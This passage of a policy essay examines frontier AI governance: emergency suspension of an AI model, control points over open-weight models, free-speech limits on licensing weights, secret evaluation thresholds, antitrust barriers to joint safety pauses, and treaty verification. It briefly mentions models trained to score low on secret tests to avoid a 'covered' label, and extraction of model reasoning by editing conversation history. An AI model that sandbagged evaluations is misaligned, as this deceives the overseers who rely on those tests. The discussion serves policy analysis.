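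Anthropic could probably have taken a partial measure in June by widening Fable's filters while CAISI investigated. The filters already blocked many cybersecurity requests, and widening them would have annoyed more honest users. The FRONTIER Act permits orders limited to particular people, uses or channels, but it doesn't require the secretary to prefer the least disruptive order that would work. Rasser proposes a permanent agency to review the security of frontier models and makes proportionate remedies central to the proposal.

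A time limit matters because *q* changes quickly. After two weeks of testing, the parties knew far more about Amazon's report than they had on the first evening. If an order lapses unless officials make a new finding, they have to look at that evidence before renewing it. Lutnick's letter had no end date, so Anthropic had to negotiate to get it lifted.

### Political abuse, industry capture and delay

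Giving a politician the power to switch off a company's main product invites abuse, as the dispute over Anthropic's supply chain label suggests. In late August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the label was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that an empty appeal to national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

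That ruling didn't concern the export controls, and nobody has shown that the controls were retaliation. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, couldn't tell whether they were "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about security, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Officials can't dispel that doubt while their reasons are secret, even if they acted in good faith.

The danger of abuse is a better argument for a narrow statute than for no statute, because the government has already used such a power without a statute. But the statute has to constrain whoever holds the power. The FRONTIER Act leaves the final decision to the commerce secretary, a political appointee, who must consult the department's new AI security official but can reject the advice. Congress could require the two to agree, or at least require the secretary to publish any disagreement along with the order.

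Another concern is capture, in which an agency that depends on industry for expertise may come to share its interests. Rasser replies that the existing system is already open to capture, because one company's unvalidated claim about another's product set off a worldwide shutdown. This is a persuasive criticism of what happened in June, but it doesn't show that a new agency would be independent. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would face some of the same pressure, because they would be hired by the developers they assess. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules, and verifiers could lose their licences, but it also weakens their accountability by protecting them from almost all lawsuits if a model they have assessed causes a catastrophe.

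Compulsory testing before release is the main source of concern about delay. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would have no deadline for finishing a test, and the text doesn't make clear whether a developer could release the model while waiting for the results. An emergency power causes less delay because it applies only when something has gone wrong, but by then attackers may have had the model for days. A short testing period with a fixed deadline would catch some of those dangers earlier, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

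## What else needs public authority: outsiders, secret intelligence, competition law and treaties

The Commerce Department took Fable off the market without Anthropic's consent, but developers could agree in advance to let others suspend their models. For example, five developers could sign a contract that lets an independent panel suspend any of their models for two weeks, and each could leave $500 million with a trustee as security. Emergency powers over willing developers therefore don't strictly need a government. A useful test is to treat a function as exclusively public if no contract among willing companies could supply it.

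The test assumes ordinary courts, because somebody has to enforce the contract. Much of a safety baseline needs no other public authority. Companies can hire evaluators, agree on thresholds, open their records to an auditor and accept financial penalties. A government may still do some of this better, since it can prosecute people who lie to its investigators. But companies can't use contracts to bind outsiders, release secret intelligence, exempt rivals from competition law or restrain a foreign state.

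### Developers who refuse to join

A contract binds only those who sign it. This is a serious weakness in preventing misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model. Suppose nine developers' models refuse a dangerous request 99% of the time, and a tenth developer's refuses it 10% of the time. The average refusal rate is about 90%, but an attacker who uses the tenth model succeeds nine times out of ten.

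Suppliers could pressure the tenth developer by refusing to sell it chips or computing time. They would have to act together, or the developer could buy from any supplier still willing to sell, but a joint boycott may break competition law. A legislature can instead require every developer in the country to adopt the safeguard.

A legislature can also regulate foreign developers that want to sell in its market, as the EU does through the AI Act. It has much less influence over a foreign developer that gives its model away. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months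 in 2025.

If an American company releases a closed model with a new hacking skill on 1 January, an open-weight model should therefore match it between May and August. Safeguards on the closed model give defenders those months to patch their systems but don't stop the skill from spreading. Nobody can recall published weights, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). A developer can attach a licence that forbids misuse, but a criminal who downloads the model anonymously has little reason to obey it.

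### Where the law can still reach open-weight models

| Point of control | What a law can require | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Domestic developers test a model before publishing its weights | Foreign developers |
| Chips | Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips abroad | Models already published, and those that run on a laptop |
| Hosting | Cloud companies check their customers and cut off attackers | Attackers with their own hardware |
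| Government purchasing | Agencies and contractors avoid certain models | Private users |

Hosting may be the most useful of these against ordinary criminals, because many large models need specialised hardware that few people own. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models after training. Major providers already run the technology behind 15 of them commercially, but none would be adequate against a well-resourced state that runs a model itself. Retraining also removes restrictions inside the model, although a host's own checks can survive. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the 20 and gave five of them the same rating.

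A foreign developer may also have business interests that a government can threaten. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese developers give away their model weights and sell services around them. A government can regulate those services in its own market, even though it can't retrieve the free copies of the weights.

Export controls have little effect on weights that anybody can download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that the controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A US rule from January 2025 controlled exports of advanced chips and some closed model weights but excluded published weights (*The Open Weight Paradox*). The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. According to an article in Just Security, controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check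 who was downloading them, and would do little about domestic misuse.

The Commerce Department could put Chinese developers on its Entity List, so that American suppliers would need a licence to export to them. It had not done so by mid-October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Listing a developer could make it harder for the company to buy chips for its next model, but wouldn't stop Americans from using the current one. Zhou says the American response relies instead on purchasing bans, competition from American open-weight models, and technical defences against distillation. Anthropic, for instance, now stops users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning.

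Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. That requirement is reasonable for domestic developers, who can test a model before publishing it. As for foreign developers, Hedlin wants the United States to respond by developing safer open-weight models of its own. Honest users might switch to those, but an attacker would still choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

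### The free-speech objection to licensing weights

A law requiring American developers to get permission before publishing weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that require official approval before publication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

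The closest precedent is a 1999 case in which a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's export licensing of it was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. A developer would find it harder to argue that weights are speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and nobody can read the billions of numbers in a weights file that way. But researchers study published weights, and publishing them can be part of communicating a scientific result.

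*Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship, suggests that a licensing law would need procedural safeguards. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the film was not protected by the First Amendment. A law on model weights might give officials 30 days to test a model, after which the developer could publish the weights unless the government had sued. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's testing programme would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge because it has no deadline.

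These limits apply only to governments, which need restraining because only they can forbid an unwilling developer to publish. Companies could lawfully decide not to publish dangerous weights without raising any constitutional question.

### Tests that depend on secrets

An examiner testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon has to know which of its answers are correct. American law treats nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone works it out, even outside government. A company therefore can't safely write its own answer key, and it can't buy one from another company.

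Cyber tests depend less on secrets, because thousands of software flaws are public. But a model's training data may include those flaws, in which case a test measures memory as well as skill. Intelligence agencies know of unpublished flaws and attack methods, so they can set problems that can't have been in the training data. Private security firms can do the same with flaws they find themselves. Government may still do cyber testing better, but for nuclear weapons it controls the knowledge that the test requires. Biology lies somewhere in between, because much of the science is public but what a government knows about other countries' weapons programmes is not.

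Officials can sometimes turn secret knowledge into a form that a company can use. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its engineers were allowed to see. They used it to build a filter that separates questions about nuclear weapons from questions about nuclear power or nuclear medicine, without needing to know why each sign was on the list.

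Officials can likewise judge a developer's model against a threshold the developer can't see, such as the one for covered frontier models. Tillipman points out that the NSA's director can designate a model as covered under Executive Order 14409 even if the developer never asked for a decision. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may learn that its model is covered without learning why.

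A developer learns very little from a bare yes or no. Suppose the secret threshold is 60 successes in 100 independent tasks, and a model succeeds at 58% of such tasks on average. It would still reach 60 by chance in about four out of ten runs of the test. The developer couldn't tell this result from that of a model that solved 95 tasks, so it wouldn't know whether to ask for a second run or rebuild its safeguards.

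### The case for a secret threshold, and its limits

Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training their models to get the desired result. That result might be a low score, since a model that looks less capable may avoid the covered label. Published questions could also show attackers which undisclosed flaws the government knows about.

None of these reasons justifies hiding what the test measures or how a developer can dispute the result. But Tillipman notes that the order does not guarantee developers any process or remedy, even if the covered label affects who wins a government contract.

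American courts have dealt with a similar problem in foreign investment. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to reply, but that Ralls had no right to see the classified evidence. An AI developer might find it harder to win the same rights, because Ralls had lost property, whereas the covered label imposes no legal duty by itself.

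Tillipman's proposed public standard with a classified annex would give developers more information. The public part might, for example, cover any model that can, with specified tools and budget, complete half of a set of attacks on well-defended networks, each of which would take a skilled professional at least a week. The annex would contain the actual networks and flaws. A developer could then build a practice version of the test and estimate its model's result months before release.

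A developer should also receive its score, the margin of error and the broad type of task its model solved. If the developer disputed the result, a second assessor with a security clearance could repeat the test, and a judge could review any remaining dispute in a closed hearing. A single institution holding every unreleased model would be an attractive target for spies and industry influence. Using several approved assessors, as Tillipman proposes, would reduce that danger but create more places from which a model could leak.

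The main difficulty is keeping the two parts consistent. If officials made the secret tasks easier, more models would be covered without any change to the public text. Congress would need a few cleared staff to compare the annex with the published standard. Tillipman also acknowledges that CAISI, which would run the public part, lacks the necessary money and legal authority.

### When rivals may agree on safety

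The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. They treat others, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and that a joint pause closely resembles such an agreement.

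| Form of cooperation | Likely legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods and incident reports | Usually low | Each company still decides what to sell, but the exchange could reveal its plans |
| Writing a common safety standard | Usually low | The risk grows if the standard shuts out rivals |
| Each company deciding alone to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
| Separate contracts with a shared auditor that can trigger pauses | Uncertain | One company's failed test limits another company's output |
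| Agreeing to pause together | High | A court could treat the pause as an output restriction |
| Jointly refusing to supply or give access to a company | Potentially high | A court could treat the refusal as a boycott |

The features that make a pause trustworthy also increase companies' legal risk under competition law. Companies in an assurance game want firm commitments, notification when a rival fails a test, proof that the rival has stopped, and consequences for cheating. Each of these would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

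Companies might not be able to defend the pause by arguing that it made the public safer. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, professional engineers argued that they had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders, but companies can't count on that.

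Even an offer to pause can carry some risk under competition law. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, said in 2026 that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, for telling investors on a public call that it would raise prices and not compete for its only rival's customers if the rival did the same. An offer about safety is more defensible than one about prices, but both are conditional on rivals reciprocating.

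Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their loss. Suppose a court found that a joint delay had cost 10 million subscribers $5 each. Damages on that $50 million loss would be $150 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for each breach of the developer's own safety framework. A company may therefore risk far more by agreeing on a safeguard with its rivals than by dropping one of its own.

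### Does competition law really stop safety work?

The best evidence that competition law discourages AI companies from cooperating on security comes from their efforts to stop distillation. Several companies have each seen part of what they describe as a Chinese campaign to copy their models, and could identify the accounts involved more easily by comparing records. But Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), which quotes the testimony, calls antitrust fears a central obstacle but acknowledges that commercial and personal rivalries also play a part. Its authors had helped shape a bill that would relax the law, so they had a stake in the argument.

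Other evidence suggests that companies can already do a good deal together on safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

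The legal danger is real, though. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will need to prove an agreement, since companies may reach similar decisions independently.

Access programmes could also raise problems under competition law. A writer for ProMarket suggests that a court could see Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a joint refusal to deal with companies outside it. Members can use a powerful model to secure their products before their rivals can, which gives them a commercial advantage. That advantage is hard to avoid if the purpose is to let defenders use a model before attackers do.

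### Guidance from the agencies

For 24 years American companies could consult federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew them in December 2024 and in February 2026 asked for comments on a replacement. Omeed Assefi, then the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, called a replacement "key to promoting certainty", according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit protection for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by early August.

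Officials then became more sceptical. In September, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse.

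Most of the competition experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. These letters often take months, which is too slow when a company has just found a dangerous jailbreak that may work on its rivals' models.

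Federal officials can issue guidance about what they intend to do, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue companies, and only a legislature can remove that risk.

### What an exemption would change

A bipartisan group introduced such a bill in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt cooperation against specified dangers from competition law. These dangers include AI help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, theft or distillation of models by certain foreign states, and loss of human control. The bill follows a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats, but would also protect agreements to delay a model.

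Suppose two developers discover that their unreleased models can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, and agree to hold both back for 60 days. Under the bill:

1. They would send written notice of the risk and the planned delay to the Justice Department's antitrust chief before starting. They wouldn't need approval.
2. If a customer sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk. Other motives could account for no more than an "insubstantial part", so an email about keeping prices high could ruin the defence.
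3. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the delay if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the delay would probably increase the covered risks overall.

These conditions are sensible, but the protection for joint delays is too loose. The bill sets no time limit, and the notice would stay secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn why a model was late. The bill explicitly excludes price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets from the exemption for sharing information and assistance, but not from the protection for delays. Congress could improve the bill by making each delay expire after a fixed period, requiring an outside evaluator to confirm the danger, and publishing a summary of the notice.

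OpenAI's idea of a common limit on general capability would not fit easily within the bill's terms. The bill would require companies to identify a specific covered risk, whereas a cap on how well models predict text would restrict useful and dangerous abilities alike.

Government sponsorship alone wouldn't exempt meetings from competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. The same reasoning suggests that President Trump's signature on the September 2026 accord doesn't protect the signatories if their regular meetings produce an unlawful agreement.

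The Defense Production Act sets out a formal process for the government to convene companies and form voluntary agreements. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, provided that officials supervise it and the Attorney General finds that no approach less harmful to competition would work. Federal emergency managers used this process to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. But the act is mainly meant to expand supply for national defence, so officials would struggle to apply it to an agreement that held products back.

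A binding rule avoids most of these problems. Felstead notes that if a statute required every developer to stop at a stated threshold, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone. Each developer could comply without talking to its rivals. This is the strongest competition-law argument for a mandatory standard over a voluntary agreement with the same content, although it doesn't show that the content is right.

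Competition law easily meets the test for an exclusively public function, because companies can't exempt themselves by contract from a law that mainly targets contracts between them. An American exemption would also leave them subject to competition law in Europe, where the top antitrust official has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

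### Why companies can't replace a treaty

Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause include that well-resourced developers in several countries stop on the same terms and verify that the others have stopped. An American and a Chinese company could write those terms into a contract and appoint a private arbitrator, whose decisions courts in most countries would normally enforce. But the courts would do so because their governments joined a 1958 treaty on arbitration, which allows a court to refuse to enforce a decision that conflicts with its country's public policy.

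Either government could also order its company to carry on, keep foreign inspectors out of the data centre, or have somebody else train the model. A company can make promises only about its own conduct. A state that wants to restrain another state has to offer something in return, such as the same restraint on its own developers.

China's government hasn't settled how far it will restrain its companies. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open-source AI. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) reports that many observers took this as an endorsement of open releases, but that Xi also called for security and "controllability" in the same speech. An American promise of restraint might influence how China balances openness and control, but American companies can't make that promise for their government.

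Arms control offers two models for dual-use technology. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state must pass laws that bind its own people and companies. International inspectors visit chemical plants, and any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after joining it. Inspections don't guarantee compliance, since Syria used chemical weapons after joining the chemical treaty in 2013, but they give other states a lawful way to investigate.

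In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that states could constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Larger violations would be easier for inspectors to detect. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days and draw around 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding that. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 290 chips over the same period, few enough to fit in an ordinary office building.

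Small training runs matter more as models gain ability after training. In Ansari's example, a capability takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one attempt, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make many attempts and reason for longer. A treaty that covered only large training runs would miss the second model. Inspectors would also have to monitor how companies and governments use their chips, which is more intrusive and would expose commercial and military secrets.

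### What governments have done instead

No treaty yet limits the dangerous capabilities of AI models. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, legally binds states that ratify it. But it deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't require states to apply it to activities that protect national security.

Governments have cooperated more on measurement. An international network of AI institutes and offices from nine countries and the EU first met in November 2024. Its members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. Members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model, partly to learn whether their methods give comparable results in different languages. This work would help a future treaty, because states can't verify a limit on capability until they agree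 on how to measure it.

The network's members share methods voluntarily and have no power to inspect a developer or restrict a model. Companies could have arranged many of these exercises by contract, although governments can more easily bring in classified expertise. The American and British institutes found weak safeguards on Kimi K3 but had no authority to make Moonshot AI strengthen them.
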